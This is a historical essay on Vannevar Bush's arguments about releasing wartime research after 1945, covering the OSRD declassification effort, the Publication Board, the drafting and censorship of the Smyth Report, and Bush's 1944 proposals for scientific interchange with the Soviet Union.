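# Vannevar Bush on scientific secrecy and declassification after 1945

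## Bush's 1945 recommendation to release wartime research

Vannevar Bush (1890–1974) was an American electrical engineer who directed his country's military research during the Second World War. In 1944 and 1945, before the war ended, he argued that the government should publish most of the findings but keep the details of weapons secret. Bush had previously been dean of engineering and vice president at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In June 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt set up the National Defense Research Committee, with Bush as chairman, to bring civilian scientists into weapons work. The committee lacked both the money and the authority to put inventions into production, so a year later Roosevelt created a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), and made Bush its director. OSRD worked mainly through contracts with universities and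 companies, in fields including radar, explosives and medicine. It had spent $450 million by the end of the war, according to the Library of Congress's *The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) Collection*. Bush ran it from the Carnegie Institution's headquarters in Washington, where uniformed guards stood at the doors, according to Carnegie Science.

Most of the work was secret. Officials classified a document by marking it restricted, confidential or secret, and only authorized people could then read it. To declassify it, they removed the marking, and anyone could publish it. OSRD also practised compartmentalization, giving each worker only the information needed for their task. In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, his report to the President on postwar research, Bush (1945) called this an emergency measure that prevented "the continuous cross-fertilization so essential to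 fruitful scientific effort".

He had nevertheless helped build the system. The historian Alex Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* reproduces a letter Bush wrote on 28 February 1942, after the Navy refused a security clearance to Arthur Compton, a leading physicist in the uranium work, because of political petitions Compton had signed. Bush overrode the refusal. He reasoned that a scientist who might be a security risk could spread less information from inside the project, under oath and observation, than from outside it. He added that if the work came near practical results, it would be well to "put under thorough control practically every physicist in the country" who knew the subject, though that time had not arrived. Two weeks later Roosevelt authorized the effort to build a bomb and, in a note to Bush, demanded "absolute secrecy". General Leslie Groves, who ran the resulting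 Manhattan Project for the Army, made compartmentalization far stricter than most of its scientists wanted.

### Roosevelt's question and the Stewart committee

On 17 November 1944 Roosevelt wrote to Bush with four questions about science after the war. Three concerned medical research, government aid to research, and the training of young scientists, and Bush's answers to them led to the National Science Foundation. In the first question, Roosevelt asked what the government could do to make the contributions to scientific knowledge made during the war known to the world as soon as possible. He wanted this to lead to new businesses and jobs for returning servicemen, but publication had to be consistent with military security and approved beforehand by the military authorities. Bush was therefore advising on how much to release, how soon and by what means, after the President had already given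 the military a veto.

Bush gave the question to a committee under Irvin Stewart, OSRD's executive secretary. Its eight members included the presidents of Harvard, MIT and Williams College. Several members held posts in OSRD, but none was a serving military officer. The committee replied on 9 January 1945, and Bush printed its report as an appendix to his own.

Much of the committee's case was about teaching. The draft and war work had deprived the country of several graduating classes of scientists and engineers, and the committee wrote that it would be "a tragedy" to train a returning soldier in the science of 1940 rather than 1945. Soldiers waiting overseas for a ship home could start at once in Army universities if they had printed material and instructors who knew the new techniques. The committee also wrote that compartmentalization had left the country's large fund of new findings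 scattered among individual scientists, none of whom had access to all of it.

The committee proposed releasing scientific information, with few exceptions, as soon as the enemy could no longer use it in World War II. It expected security rules to be an obstacle, so it recommended a board of Army, Navy and civilian members to deal with them. The board would sit inside the National Academy of Sciences, a private body of leading scientists that advises the government. Bush had recently proposed such a board. The committee also thought agencies might not free their researchers to write, so it wanted manuscripts prepared in the last months of each contract, while the staff was still together and had the records at hand.

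### The argument of chapter 5

Bush signed *Science—the Endless Frontier* on 5 July 1945 and addressed it to Harry Truman, who had become President on Roosevelt's death in April. Its fifth chapter deals with secrecy, and Bush took the central passage from the Stewart committee nearly word for word. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Scientists in other countries will in time rediscover everything the United States now holds secret.
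2. Restriction slows American research, because researchers cannot build on findings they are not allowed to read.
3. Future security depends on how fast American science advances, more than on keeping rivals from what it already knows.
4. Industry and teachers can have most of the information they need without learning how it is embodied in actual military equipment.
5. Therefore the government should release most of the remaining classified scientific material as soon as there is ground for belief that the enemy cannot turn it against the United States in this war.

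Bush recommended releasing "most" of the research and accepted that some information had to stay secret. He allowed military security to override publication, and his proposal did not cover the designs of weapons and devices. But he did not list the subjects to withhold or explain how to decide whether to release a finding that was both general science and central to how a weapon worked.

Bush's evidence that release could work came from medicine. During OSRD's first year, the Secretaries of War and the Navy decided to withhold medical findings only if they promised a military advantage. Researchers published several hundred articles in professional journals during the war, and what stayed secret was mostly information of immediate importance at the front or hints about strategy. The precedent shows that officials could make openness the default even in wartime. But medicine is the easiest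 case, since a better treatment for wounds or malaria gives an enemy little it can use as a weapon.

Bush's argument depends most on the claim about rediscovery, which is also its least exact claim. He wrote "in time" without giving a number of years. Suppose a foreign laboratory would need two years to reach an American result by itself. Publishing the result saves the laboratory those two years, while American researchers gain whatever they can build on it in the meantime. If the laboratory would need twenty years, publication saves it ten times as much, and it becomes much harder to argue that faster progress at home makes up for this. Bush's conclusion therefore follows easily if the interval is short but may fail if it is long. He had some evidence that the interval was often short, although he used it for another purpose. In numerous cases during the war, American groups cut off from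 one another by secrecy had found the same thing independently. Those groups, however, shared training, money and a set of military problems. Elsewhere in the same report, Bush described Europe as "ravaged" and no longer a source of fundamental knowledge, which suggests that rediscovery there would be slow.

Bush's argument that spreading research findings would strengthen security has a related gap. Foreign scientists also read journals, so publication speeds up their work too. Bush needed a reason to think that Americans would make more of a shared finding than their rivals would. He could have cited the size of American industry and the undamaged state of American laboratories, but he did not.

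Findings were harder to separate from devices than the chapter implied. As Bush explained in his own summary, most war research had applied existing science to military problems and had added little basic science. OSRD's files therefore contained mainly techniques, which were closely tied to the devices that used them.

Finally, the timing rule applied only to the present war. Germany had surrendered in May, and Japan surrendered within six weeks of Bush's signature, leaving no enemy who could use anything "in this war". Read literally, the rule then released nearly everything except the details of equipment. Any case for withholding more had to rest on future enemies, and Bush's only response to that concern was his argument about rediscovery and speed.

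Bush also wanted release to be uniform. The Army, the Navy, OSRD, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, universities and companies had all done secret research, often on the same questions. If one agency let its scientists publish a discovery while another kept it secret, the second agency's scientists would lose the credit, and Bush expected their morale and efficiency to suffer. The United States held some of the secrets jointly with Britain and other allies, so he wanted to agree on release dates with them to avoid friction.

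### Two boards and one imagined radar report

To manage all this, Bush recommended a board with equal numbers of scientists and military men. He no longer placed it in the National Academy of Sciences, and the chapter doesn't explain the change. A dispute that spring may explain it. The Academy had set up a separate board to plan weapons research, and in March the Budget Director, Harold Smith, warned Roosevelt that such a body "would not be responsible to any part of the Government". Roosevelt then blocked that board's funds, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Postwar Organization of Science*. A declassification board at the Academy would have met the same objection.

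Truman had already created a board on 8 June, four weeks before Bush signed his report, through the order that the Truman Library publishes as *Executive Order 9568*. Bush's chapter nevertheless recommends a board as if none existed. According to the National Agricultural Library's *United States Publication Board Documents*, the idea for Truman's board came from Ralph Shaw, a librarian at the Department of Agriculture. The board's membership suited a programme for supplying industry with information.

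| | Bush's proposed board | Publication Board |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Scientists and military men in equal numbers | Director of War Mobilization and Reconversion (chairman), the Attorney General, and the Secretaries of the Interior, Agriculture, Commerce and Labor |
| Working scientists | Half the seats | No seats; OSRD may send one liaison officer, who can attend and speak |
| Task | "Pass upon" declassification and control release | Advise the Director, who recommends release |
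| Final decision | Left unclear | Secretary of War or Secretary of the Navy |
| Subjects out of reach | None named | Any "closed field" the President declares |

In a hypothetical secret report from MIT's radar laboratory in 1944, half the text explains how to reduce noise in a microwave receiver, which would interest any telephone or television engineer. The other half describes a bombing radar built around that receiver.

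Under Bush's plan, a report covering both receiver theory and a bombing set, for example, would go to a board with equal numbers of physicists and officers. They would be able to separate the theory from the set, and would clear the theory. Before releasing it, they would check whether Army, Navy and British laboratories had the same result, and the restriction would then be lifted for all of them at once. Meanwhile, OSRD would have kept the authors employed long enough to turn their notes into a readable text, which a publisher would sell at a low price. It is uncertain what would happen if the Secretary of the Navy objected. Bush first described the board as recommending release and advising the Secretaries of War and the Navy, but his formal recommendation gave it the power to control release. Roosevelt's condition of prior military approval suggests that the Secretary could still have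 refused.

Before a radar report can be released under Truman's order, someone must check that radar is not in a field the President has closed. If it isn't, the Director of War Mobilization and Reconversion discusses the report with the agency that classified it, and may recommend release even if that agency objects. Because both services use radar, the recommendation goes to the Secretary of War and the Secretary of the Navy, whose decision on security is final. If both approve release, librarians working for the Board write a short abstract, print it in a weekly bulletin with a price, and send the report to a government library. An engineer can then order a copy on microfilm or as a photostat.

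The receiver theory would probably be released under either procedure. The procedures would differ more over a doubtful case, where the advice given to the official with the veto matters more than the veto itself. On Bush's board, officers would already have agreed with physicists that a finding was safe to release, and a Secretary would have had trouble refusing them. The Publication Board's members ran civilian departments and lacked the technical standing to argue with the Navy about radar. The Director could set up committees of civilian government employees or officers to help him, but the order did not require him to consult a scientist.

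After Japan's surrender, *Executive Order 9604* (Truman, 1945) extended the Board's work to technical information taken from the enemy and again gave the final decision to the two Secretaries. Truman declared a policy of "prompt, public, free and general dissemination" for German and Japanese material, subject to military security. His June order on American research had provided for release only to the extent that it did not harm the public interest.

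### What reached the public

The Board soon had more paper than it could handle. In his April 1946 account, *The Publication Board*, Ralph Shaw estimated that the reports and publications, including captured documents as well as American ones, weighed tens of thousands of tons. Nobody had catalogued them, and they lay in boxes and caves across half the world. Shaw estimated that filming a single lot of ten thousand tons would take a hundred camera and darkroom teams more than fifty years. The Board therefore defined publication as "announcing or making known". For most reports that meant an abstract in the bulletin and a copy in a library, much less than the cheap printed works Bush had in mind.

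Shaw reported that by mid-December 1945, more than four hundred formerly classified publications had gone to depository libraries, the libraries across the country that receive government documents. This achievement was limited because the arrangement covered only publications of which an agency had 130 spare copies. The total is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the Board could clear a typescript that existed in one copy. Shaw also warned that a large part of all the material might be worthless.

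Libraries began receiving declassified OSRD reports in 1946, according to the Center for Research Libraries' *OSRD reports*. A year later, the Commerce Department office that carried out the Board's work published a sales list, *OSRD Reports* (Lowry, 1947), which indexed the declassified reports that the office could supply and that bore an OSRD number. The list shows that officials declassified work well beyond pure science. It included Norbert Wiener's mathematical study of how to predict a time series, written with anti-aircraft fire in mind, and the chemist Louis Fieser's comparative tests of incendiary mixtures. Lowry left out every unnumbered report because sorting out their bibliography would have delayed the list by months. The omission was large, since OSRD's numbers ran to more than 6,600 by the autumn of 1945, while the collection that the Library of Congress later received held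 35,000 to 40,000 reports.

Neither Lowry nor the Library counted what share of the wartime science was open by the end of the 1940s. Physics Today's *OTS Publications* (1948) announced forty-four special bibliographies in industrial fields from the same Commerce office, along with a bibliography of 1,200 reports on German science and industry and one of 523 American and British reports on atomic energy. According to Gray's *Office of Technical Services*, by 1951 the office was listing about 300 unclassified or declassified reports a month from all government-supported research. These figures show a steady flow of reports, but not whether "most" of the wartime science had been released, as Bush had asked.

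Radar is one example of how OSRD published its own research. In 1946 the National Defense Research Committee summarized its radar work in a volume stamped Secret. In the foreword, Bush and James Conant, the committee's chairman, wrote that much of the radar information was already public and that the new microwave knowledge would not go into storage to await military uses. MIT's radar laboratory was preparing some twenty-seven books for the commercial publisher McGraw-Hill on receivers, antennas, pulse generators and other components. One article was left out of that series "for security reasons" and went into the Secret volume instead. It dealt with an artificial material that absorbs radar waves and could hide a target. The laboratory thus separated general technique from military application, much as Bush had said it could. The two could hardly be separated for the absorber, since anyone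 who understood how it worked would know most of what was needed to make one.

The outcome was very different in other fields. The War and Navy Departments distributed the committee's full technical summary, which filled about seventy volumes. More than twenty of them covered submarine warfare, and Bush and Conant noted that this research remained largely classified. OSRD also commissioned popular and administrative histories. Henry Guerlac's volume on radar was due to appear with them, but the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records* lists it as an unpublished manuscript of 1947, and it was not published until 1987.

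The proximity fuze, a small radio device that sets off a shell or bomb as it nears its target, shows how far practice could depart from Bush's distinction. *A Catalog of OSRD Reports* (Weiss and White, 1952) lists, over twenty-eight pages, the fuze division's reports that were still secret seven years after the war. Many describe particular models and production lots, which Bush would also have withheld. But the list also includes a paper on the basic theory of the radio fuze and a test of how visible a puff of black powder is. The Defense Department did not clear the catalogue itself until August 1960, the year the Library of Congress took over OSRD's declassified reports. Readers still had to go to Washington to see most of them, and the Library began putting them on the open internet only in 2023, starting with transport, optics and camouflage (Library of Congress, *Opening Access to the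 Office of Scientific Research and Development*, 2023).

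## The Smyth Report on the atomic bomb, August 1945

Most OSRD reports took years to reach the public, but the War Department released an account of the atomic bomb on 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima and three days after that of Nagasaki. Henry DeWolf Smyth, who chaired Princeton's physics department and advised the Manhattan Project, wrote the account, which soon became known as the Smyth Report. It explained the physics of fission (the splitting of heavy atoms, which gives the bomb its energy) and outlined the laboratories and factories that had turned it into a weapon. In *The Smyth Report*, Wellerstein (2017) writes that he knows of no other case in which a concise history of a secret weapon came out within days of the weapon's first use. The report was a hard test of Bush's distinction between scientific knowledge and the details of weapons, because Smyth and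 his editors had to separate the two within a single project.

### Proposing the report and recruiting Smyth

Several people had the idea for the report at about the same time. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth recalled discussing it in the autumn of 1943 with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, and soon afterwards with James Conant. Bush and Conant corresponded about it in March 1944. Wellerstein traces the report to that correspondence, where he finds the motives that later shaped the text.

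On 19 September 1944 Bush and Conant wrote to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, whose support they would need for publication. In the letter, quoted in the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know*, they said that once the bombs had been used, it would be essential to give the public information about them. They proposed "a rather detailed history of the development", which would contain "all the essential scientific facts" and credit individual scientists. Smyth was already working on the report when they wrote.

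Accounts of Smyth's recruitment conflict. Graham (2025), in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, writes that Bush called Smyth to a meeting in Washington in early 1945 and assigned him the report. That date is too late, because Smyth dated the request to March 1944, after the idea had been discussed with Bush and Groves. The University of Utah dates the request to April and says Groves made it, which fits a formal letter following a spoken request. In May the Military Policy Committee, which oversaw the Manhattan Project and was chaired by Bush, approved both the report and its author. Smyth sent Groves an outline and a rough draft in August 1944, and a photograph from that autumn shows him discussing the report with the physicist Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley. Bush may have met Smyth in early 1945, but Smyth had drafted most of the chapters by February. Bush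 therefore helped to propose the report and approve Smyth, while Groves commissioned the work.

### Informing citizens and setting a boundary

Bush and Conant wanted Americans to know enough about atomic energy to decide what to do with it. Smyth gave this reason in his preface, dated 1 July 1945, to the published report, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*: "The ultimate responsibility for our nation's policy rests on its citizens". He did not expect the average citizen to understand how a bomb worked, so he wrote for engineers and scientists who could explain it to everyone else.

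Groves gave a different reason in the foreword. He wrote that the volume contained all the scientific information that could be released without harming national security, and that anyone who disclosed more without permission faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act. The roughly half a million people who had worked on the project could talk about what was in the book but had to treat everything else about the project as secret. Groves had learned the value of partial disclosure at Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State. According to Wellerstein, he had tried to ban all local news about the site and found that reporters dug up a great deal when told nothing but were usually satisfied with a little information.

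Smyth thought it curious that people who wanted to release as much as possible and people who wanted to release as little as possible had both supported an extensive report. They agreed that a book should be published but not on what it should contain. Citizens needed to know how difficult the factories were to build to judge how long the American monopoly would last, but that was among the things Groves least wanted to explain. To serve as a boundary between public and secret information, the book only had to make the line clear and be full enough that people would respect it.

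The Smyth Report's omissions also limited what could be published by physicists who had never worked on the bomb. A group at the University of Pennsylvania, who had spent the war on radar and sonar, held seminars to work out the physics behind the report and submitted a book in 1946. Security concerns delayed it until 1948, and the group agreed to drop its discussion of implosion, a method of setting off the bomb that Smyth had left out, even though they had worked it out for themselves. Mark Goodman, the son of one of the physicists, told the story in a letter printed with Graham's article.

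### The release rules of spring 1945

Smyth at first wrote with little regard for secrecy, expecting to cut the text later. He worked in an office with barred windows and an armed guard. By February 1945 he was already leaving out most numerical values. Wellerstein dates the rules that governed the cuts to April and cites a letter from Groves to Smyth of 21 May as the earliest written version. He calls them the first declassification rules for the bomb.

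Quist, in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, prints the rules, which sort information by three tests:

1. **Value.** The information is important for understanding the project as a whole, or it is of true scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
2. **Already known or easily inferred.** Competent scientists know it, or could deduce or guess it from existing knowledge once they learn that the project succeeded.
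3. **Harmless or easily found.** It has no real bearing on producing atomic bombs, or a group of fifteen scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

The rules join the first test to the second with "and", and the second to the third with "or". The natural reading is that information had to be valuable and also pass one of the other two tests. Quist says that it had to pass all three, but the report's contents favour the looser reading. Smyth described gaseous diffusion, one of the methods used at Oak Ridge in Tennessee to separate the form of uranium needed for a bomb. The principle was well known, but its use in a huge working factory clearly had a bearing on production, and no college laboratory could have shown in a year that such a factory would work.

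The third test put a figure on the rediscovery that Bush had expected only "in time". Bush may have helped set it. Groves recalled in 1946 that he had drawn up the rules in consultation with Bush, Conant and others, although Quist credits Smyth and Richard Tolman, a physicist who advised Groves, with drafting them and Conant with approving them. The threshold was cautious, because the test would withhold a result that mattered to production if a small university group would need two years to find it, even though a government laboratory might need only a few months.

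The second test permitted the release of information that a competent physicist could infer once Hiroshima had shown that a bomb was possible. According to Wellerstein, someone tightened the wording as late as 31 July, changing "can be deduced" to "will surely be deduced". A reviewer could then no longer pass an item merely because a clever outsider might work it out.

### What the editors removed

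Tolman edited and censored the manuscript with two physicists from his office, William Shurcliff and Paul Fine. He checked the final draft paragraph by paragraph against the rules. Groves and Conant also sent Smyth criticisms. They found the early drafts too technical for general readers and too focused on Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, and they wanted more people named. Groves feared that people who felt cheated of credit would claim it in public and give away secrets in the process.

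The Los Alamos chapter lost the most material. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) traces the chapter through letters between Smyth and the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer. In April 1945 Smyth explained that he could state the general problem of designing the weapon but had to remove the attempts to solve it. The nuclear physics could stay, but Groves wanted to exclude the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, because the average scientist could hardly repeat that work without materials unavailable outside the project. Smyth admitted that he was "not entirely clear how this criterion should be applied".

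Oppenheimer disliked the chapter and sent back corrections, many of them about implosion. The editors then cut implosion altogether. The published chapter gives a short administrative history and a very basic account of bomb design, and it hardly goes beyond April 1943.

Groves's criterion fits poorly with the distinction Bush drew in his own report between science and weapon design. The editors sorted knowledge by how much effort it would save a rival. The metallurgy of plutonium, an artificial element that the project had produced for bombs, was new scientific knowledge, but it was also indispensable to anyone building a weapon. Bush and Conant had asked for "all the essential scientific facts", and the rules withheld some of these because they were hard to obtain.

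### The decision to publish

While Smyth was writing the report, nobody knew whether it would be published. Officials planned it as part of a publicity programme that included statements by Truman and Stimson and newspaper stories written in advance by William Laurence of the *New York Times*. The draft was about two hundred pages, too long for Stimson to read, so on 1 August 1945 he went over an outline with Groves and his own assistants, Harvey Bundy and George Harrison.

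Stimson's diary for that day, as transcribed in Ptak (2008), records that he was "very doubtful" about publishing. He wrote that all of them would have preferred to issue nothing if they could have been sure of preventing "reckless statements by independent scientists". Since they could not, Groves had concluded that a careful official statement was "the lesser evil". Stimson considered Groves a very conservative man and was much influenced by his support. Stimson did not mention the need to inform citizens, which Bush and Conant had pressed on him the previous September. Judging by the diary, Groves's concern with control moved him instead.

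Stimson, Bundy and Harrison met Groves, Conant and Tolman the next day. Bush was not there. James Chadwick, the physicist who led Britain's scientists on the project, and Roger Makins of the British embassy attended for Britain. The Americans needed British consent to publish the report because of the Quebec Agreement, which Roosevelt and Churchill had signed in August 1943. Each government had promised not to pass information about the atomic project to third parties without the other's agreement.

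The meeting lasted two hours, and the official notes record sharp arguments on both sides, according to Wellerstein. Stimson worried that the report would help the Soviet Union. Groves and Conant tried to reassure him that it gave away nothing vital. The argument from the diary, that silence would lead to unvetted leaks because so many people knew the secret, supported their case. Chadwick had not yet read the manuscript and could not see why the Americans wanted to publish anything of the kind, and he was alarmed when he read it. After another meeting with Groves and Conant, he gave way and accepted Groves's case for a boundary, writing that a report "may well be necessary to maintain security of the really essential facts". Wellerstein adds that the British relented under pressure, so their consent is weak evidence that they thought publication wise.

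The decision on whether to release the report waited until Truman returned from the Potsdam conference. In his 1970 memoir, Bush recalled going to the White House on the morning of 9 August with Stimson, Conant, Groves, Harrison and the Secretary of State, James Byrnes. They set out the arguments for and against release. Truman leaned back, looked at the ceiling and said that he regretted having to make such decisions. Then he told them to release the report and ended the meeting. In a diary entry dated 10 August, transcribed by the Truman Library, Truman recorded a visit from much the same group "to discuss the Atom", so Bush's date may be a day early. Smyth lists Bush, Stimson and Groves among those who recommended release.

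The War Department gave the report to broadcasters for use on the evening of 11 August and to newspapers for the following morning. The intended title, "Atomic Bombs", was too revealing to print in advance, so officials had a rubber stamp made to add it at the last moment. In the rush they forgot to stamp the copies for the press and public. The long subtitle became the title, but readers called the book the Smyth Report, after its author. Princeton University Press published an edition in September that stayed on the *New York Times* bestseller list until January 1946. Bush and Conant got the wide readership they had hoped for, although sales don't measure how many buyers understood the book or changed their minds about policy.

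### The emphasis on physics

Readers of the report learned far more about physics than about the rest of the work. Rebecca Press Schwartz (2008), in *The making of the history of the atomic bomb*, studied the report's drafts and its influence on later writers. She attributes the emphasis to Smyth's own sense, as a physicist, of which science was interesting, and to the censors' belief that basic physics was less likely to reveal critical secrets than chemistry or engineering. She also argues that later histories repeated this emphasis, which led people to see the bomb as mainly the work of physicists.

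The project's staffing was very different from the report's picture of it. In August 1944, the explicitly physics divisions at Los Alamos had about 20 per cent of the personnel, chemistry had 22 per cent, and engineering and ordnance had 28 per cent. Wellerstein, who gives these figures, cautions that many divisions mixed several disciplines. Hanford consumed a fifth of the whole project's resources, but by Wellerstein's count the report gave it two paragraphs. Chemists and metallurgists wrote Smyth angry letters for years.

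Wellerstein accepts both of Schwartz's reasons but thinks readers of her work have underrated the first. Physicists dominated the project's leadership, and fission made the bomb unlike any earlier weapon. He rejects a third explanation, proposed by the historian Jimena Canales in 2017, that officials played down chemistry to keep the public from associating the bomb with poison gas. He has found no document connecting that worry to the report. The timing also makes it unlikely, since Smyth's text was finished by 31 July and officials became seriously concerned about reports of radiation sickness only after the bombings.

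Graham goes further and calls the report a successful misinformation campaign. The physicist Frank von Hippel replied in a letter to the same magazine that the report's information was accurate and that its purpose was to show where the secrecy lines lay. Von Hippel is right that leaving things out is different from stating falsehoods. Smyth wrote in the preface that secrecy had affected the emphasis and that he had omitted "many interesting developments", but he did not mark the gaps. As Wellerstein points out, an untrained reader could take the chapter on gaseous diffusion for a detailed account, although it says almost nothing about the practical problems of building a plant. This worked against Bush's purpose, because someone who believed that a few brilliant physicists had made the bomb would have had a poor basis for judging how soon another country could make one, or whether inspectors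 could find the factories.

### Soviet use of the report

Critics soon complained that the report had revealed too much to the Soviet Union. Quist writes that David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said at his Senate confirmation hearings that its release was a serious breach of security. Other accounts attribute a similar remark to Lewis Strauss, another commissioner. Dwight Eisenhower later said, knowing Smyth was in the room, that the report had given away "too many details, to no useful purpose".

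Soviet officials valued the report. They had typeset a Russian translation by mid-November 1945 and published about 30,000 copies at the end of January 1946, many of which went to scientists and engineers in their own bomb project. The historian David Holloway has found several cases in which Soviet scientists consulted the report when they met an obstacle. It was probably most useful as a guide to which methods were worth trying. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a chemist in the French atomic programme, called such details "invaluable" to any country starting out, because a laboratory that knows which approaches have succeeded can avoid spending money on the failures. He still thought publication was wise on balance, for much the same reason as Chadwick.

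Smyth's main reply to the critics was that the report was not a blueprint. He said it withheld the nature of the diffusion barriers (the special filters on which the Oak Ridge plant depended) and an effect that had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from running. The first printing, however, alluded to the Hanford effect in one sentence. Groves had that sentence removed from the Princeton edition, but the Soviet translators compared the two versions and noticed the deletion, which drew attention to what Groves wanted to hide.

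Quist reports Chadwick's estimate that the Smyth Report would save a foreign government no more than three months. Leo Szilard, a physicist on the project who opposed Groves on secrecy, told Congress in October 1945 that using the bomb had disclosed half of its scientific secrets and that the report had disclosed half of the remainder. He was counting only scientific secrets, and he thought that what remained was engineering know-how. Groves told the same hearings that the biggest secret had been that the bomb worked. Nobody could have kept that secret after Hiroshima. Neither Chadwick nor Szilard based his estimate on knowledge of the Soviet programme, and Smyth thought it impossible to work out how much any country owed to American publications or to spies.

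Soviet espionage weakens the case against the report. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which Smyth had left out of the report. Smyth wrote that the discovery of espionage removed any doubt he had about publishing. Bush and Groves could not have relied on this in August 1945 because they did not know about the spies. The book was still useful to Soviet planners, who had to restrict stolen documents to a few trusted people but could give a published book to every engineer who needed to understand the general plan.

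Smyth also pointed out that the Soviet Union quickly developed the hydrogen bomb even though the United States released no official information on it. His example shows that secrecy could fail to preserve an American lead. It is weaker evidence of the report's effect in 1945, because by the time Soviet scientists built a hydrogen bomb, they already had the factories, materials and trained staff they had lacked when they first read the report.

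## Atomic secrecy, the Soviet Union and American law, 1944 to 1949

Almost a year before Hiroshima, Bush began to worry about how the Soviet Union would react to American secrecy. On 22 September 1944 Roosevelt called him to the White House without telling him why. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, and Admiral William Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, were also there. Roosevelt was alarmed that Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, knew something of the bomb project and had been discussing its future with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. Roosevelt then said he favoured complete interchange with Britain after the war, apparently on the basis that the two countries would use the bomb jointly or not at all.

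Bush (1944), in *Bush's Memo of Conference*, wrote that he could not speak his mind in front of Cherwell. He thought a close arrangement with Britain that ignored the rest of the world might badly damage relations with Russia. He said instead that scientists would publish the scientific side freely after the war, and that he hoped the Russians would join in. He also told Roosevelt that the government should disclose almost all aspects of the project once it used the bomb or the war ended.

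Bush did not know that Roosevelt and Churchill had already agreed, in a note dated 18 September, to continue their atomic collaboration after the war. They had also rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb in order to reach an agreement on its control. Roosevelt showed the note to none of his advisers, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. Bush also misjudged Bohr, believing that he wanted Britain and America to keep the peace by controlling the bomb together. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Bohr wanted the United States to inform the Soviet Union and negotiate international control, which was close to the view Bush was reaching himself.

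The next day Bush told Conant that they were not the President's normal advisers on foreign relations, but he thought they should urge those advisers to give advice "even if it is not called for" (Atomic Archive, *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, 1944). On 25 September he went to Stimson. A second *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), also from the Atomic Archive, describes the meeting and sets out the core of his argument. If America and Britain kept the bomb to themselves to control the peace of the world, Russia might make extraordinary efforts to catch up in secret, and a clash might follow in perhaps twenty years. If all countries exchanged their science completely, there would be much less danger of a secret arms race. Bush also wanted the government to study an international agreement on control. Stimson agreed that it should, but he doubted that anyone could hold Roosevelt's attention long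 enough. Bush offered to write a short paper with Conant.

### The paper of 30 September 1944

In the paper, Bush and Conant estimated that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years and warned that the United States could not monopolize the raw materials. They proposed a free interchange of all scientific information under an international organization, but manufacturing and military details would stay secret. The organization's inspectors could enter any laboratory, factory or military site in the world. Turchetti (2020), in *The (Science Diplomacy) Origins of the Cold War*, quotes their claim that interchange would be "a great step forward in removing some of the dangers to civilization".

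Publishing physics does not by itself stop a government from building a bomb. In a letter to Conant on 24 October, Bush explained how he thought openness would help, using the example of biological weapons. He could discuss these more openly, and he called them "an entering wedge" for the larger problem. If biologists from all countries met often and pooled their public health information, he wrote, there was a fair chance that a large secret weapons programme would become known. Wellerstein (2012), in *Biological Warfare*, finds this naive: "An invitation to a conference is not a verification mechanism." Governments can run hidden programmes, and scientists can deceive their colleagues. Bush and Conant's plan for the bomb was stronger because it included inspection, but it therefore depended on Stalin letting foreigners into his military sites.

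The Soviet Union had also begun work on a bomb before Bush warned that American secrecy might provoke it to do so. Scientific interchange could therefore have made the Soviet programme smaller or less urgent, but could not have stopped it from starting.

Neither Bush nor Stimson sent the paper to Roosevelt, who died the following April. In May 1945 Bush and Conant put their case to the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials that Stimson had formed to advise on the bomb. Groves told the committee that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, wanted the United States to push ahead alone and use its monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. The committee mostly followed Byrnes. On 6 June Stimson told Truman that the United States should disclose no secrets until international control was in place, whereas Bush had hoped that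 sharing the science would help bring that control about.

### Shurcliff's objection

By late 1944 most people in the project who thought about postwar policy shared Bush's opinion of secrecy. William Shurcliff, the physicist who later helped to edit the Smyth Report, did not. On 8 December he sent Tolman a seven-page memorandum on two claims that he had never heard anyone dispute: that keeping the details of the bomb secret would not make the country safe, and that "keeping ahead" would. He thought both claims "more true than false" but seriously inadequate. *Shurcliff on Secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2013) prints long extracts from the memorandum.

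Shurcliff expected secrecy to provide security for many years, especially against the many smaller countries that could not develop a bomb by themselves. His evidence came from his job at OSRD, where he handled intelligence on enemy equipment. Prisoners, neutrals and agents had supplied many fragments of information about German infrared receivers, a radio-controlled glider bomb and the V-1 flying bomb, but the Allies lacked the important engineering data on each until they captured a reasonably intact specimen. He concluded that a government had a good chance of keeping such data from an enemy for years and perhaps decades.

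Shurcliff doubted that keeping ahead would help, because even an obsolete atomic bomb could destroy a country's main cities in an hour, before anyone declared war. This is a serious objection to Bush's argument, seven months later in *Science—the Endless Frontier*, that future security depended on the speed of American research. Better radar gives a country a real advantage over one with older radar, but a country with better atomic bombs can still lose its cities to a rival whose bombs are ten years out of date. Shurcliff's point about small countries also exposed a gap in the September paper, whose estimate of three or four years applied to a great power with large industries.

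Tolman passed the memorandum to Bush, who sent it on to Stimson's assistant, Harvey Bundy, with a note calling it "the pessimistic viewpoint" and urging him to read it. Bush added that "while scientific interchange is inevitable, transmission of details of weapons is not". This distinction fits Shurcliff's evidence, since all his examples concerned engineering details, but it leaves open how much published science would help a small country. The word "inevitable" also weakens the proposal Bush had made in September. If scientists were going to exchange their findings anyway, the United States could gain little by offering to permit it, although governments could still negotiate over inspection.

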